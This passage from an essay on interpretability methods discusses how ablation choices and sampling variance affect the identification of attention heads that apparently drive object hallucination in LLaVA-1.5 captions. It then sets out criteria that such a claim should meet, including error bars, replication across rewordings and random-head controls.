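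The importance of a single head also depends on the task. Replacing the head's output with its output on the photograph with the wall measures how much it helps decide between "bench" and "wall". Zero ablation measures a much broader contribution, including whatever the head does to keep the sentence in English. It makes little sense to ask which replacement gives the head's true importance without specifying the task.

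*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) finds that the effect of a connection varies widely between inputs. Gradient-based estimates add further variation, often so much that the noise exceeds the signal. The circuit a researcher finds therefore depends heavily on the sample. According to the paper, a model might contain several circuits that explain its behavior equally well, in which case no amount of data would single one out. But unstable results don't prove this, and a larger sample or a better estimator might remove part of the instability.

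For the heads in LLaVA, a rough calculation shows why sample size matters. The largest contrastive scores are around 0.01. Suppose a head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.10 across words, which is an invented but not extravagant figure. With 400 words, the average has a standard error of

$$\frac{0.10}{\sqrt{400}}=0.005 .$$

A head with a true effect of 0.010 can then easily come out at 0.005, and one with a true effect of 0.004 can come out at 0.009. The very top of the list may be reliable, but the order around 20th place would be close to random. Publishing an error bar for each head would show how far down the list the ranking can be trusted.

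Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish three kinds of variation. A circuit can change with a new sample from the same distribution, it can change when the prompts are rephrased, and its performance can vary from one example to another. Their method, CEAP, substantially reduces the variation between samples. They consider the variation between examples mostly harmless, since the worst scores often come from how the measure is defined and not from defects in the circuit.

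Wu and colleagues argue that differently worded prompts for the same task tend to activate different circuits, so no single circuit may cover the whole task. If this holds for VLMs, the heads found to cause hallucination with the prompt "Please describe the image in detail" might not be the ones that cause it with "What's going on here?"

The evidence from VLMs is more encouraging. Kim and colleagues got very similar coefficients with nine rewordings of their question, though all nine asked for the same single word. Together with the multiple-choice result, this suggests that rewording a request is fairly safe as long as the form of the answer stays the same. Nobody has tested this for invented objects in captions, where rewording the request can also change the caption's length and which objects it mentions.

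### What a claim about a driving head should survive

If a certain head drives the hallucinated "bench" in LLaVA-1.5's captions, removing it should lower the logit of "bench" clearly more than that of "wall" at the same position, and more than those of real objects at similar points in other captions. The first evidence needed for such a claim is therefore the effect on each word separately.

The head should also rank near the top when its output is replaced in at least two ways, including with its output from a run on another photograph. A head that ranks high only under zero ablation may just supply a constant output.

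A head that is said to cause hallucination should reappear when someone repeats the search on new images, with reworded requests and labels that a person has checked. The results should include error bars and the overlap between the top heads from each search. If the claim is about hallucination in general, the search should cover questions as well as captions. If the head has an effect only in captions, the claim should be limited to captions.

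Finally, the head has to affect hallucination when the model writes freely. The usual controls are to compare the head with several random sets of heads from the same layers, to compare captions of similar length, and to remove heads in groups as well as alone, because self-repair can hide a single head's effect.

Part of this comparison could be done without running the model again. Yang and colleagues have already scored all 1,024 heads of LLaVA-1.5-7B using probability and log probability, and using zero and mean ablation. A few lines of code would count how many of the top 20 heads the resulting lists share.
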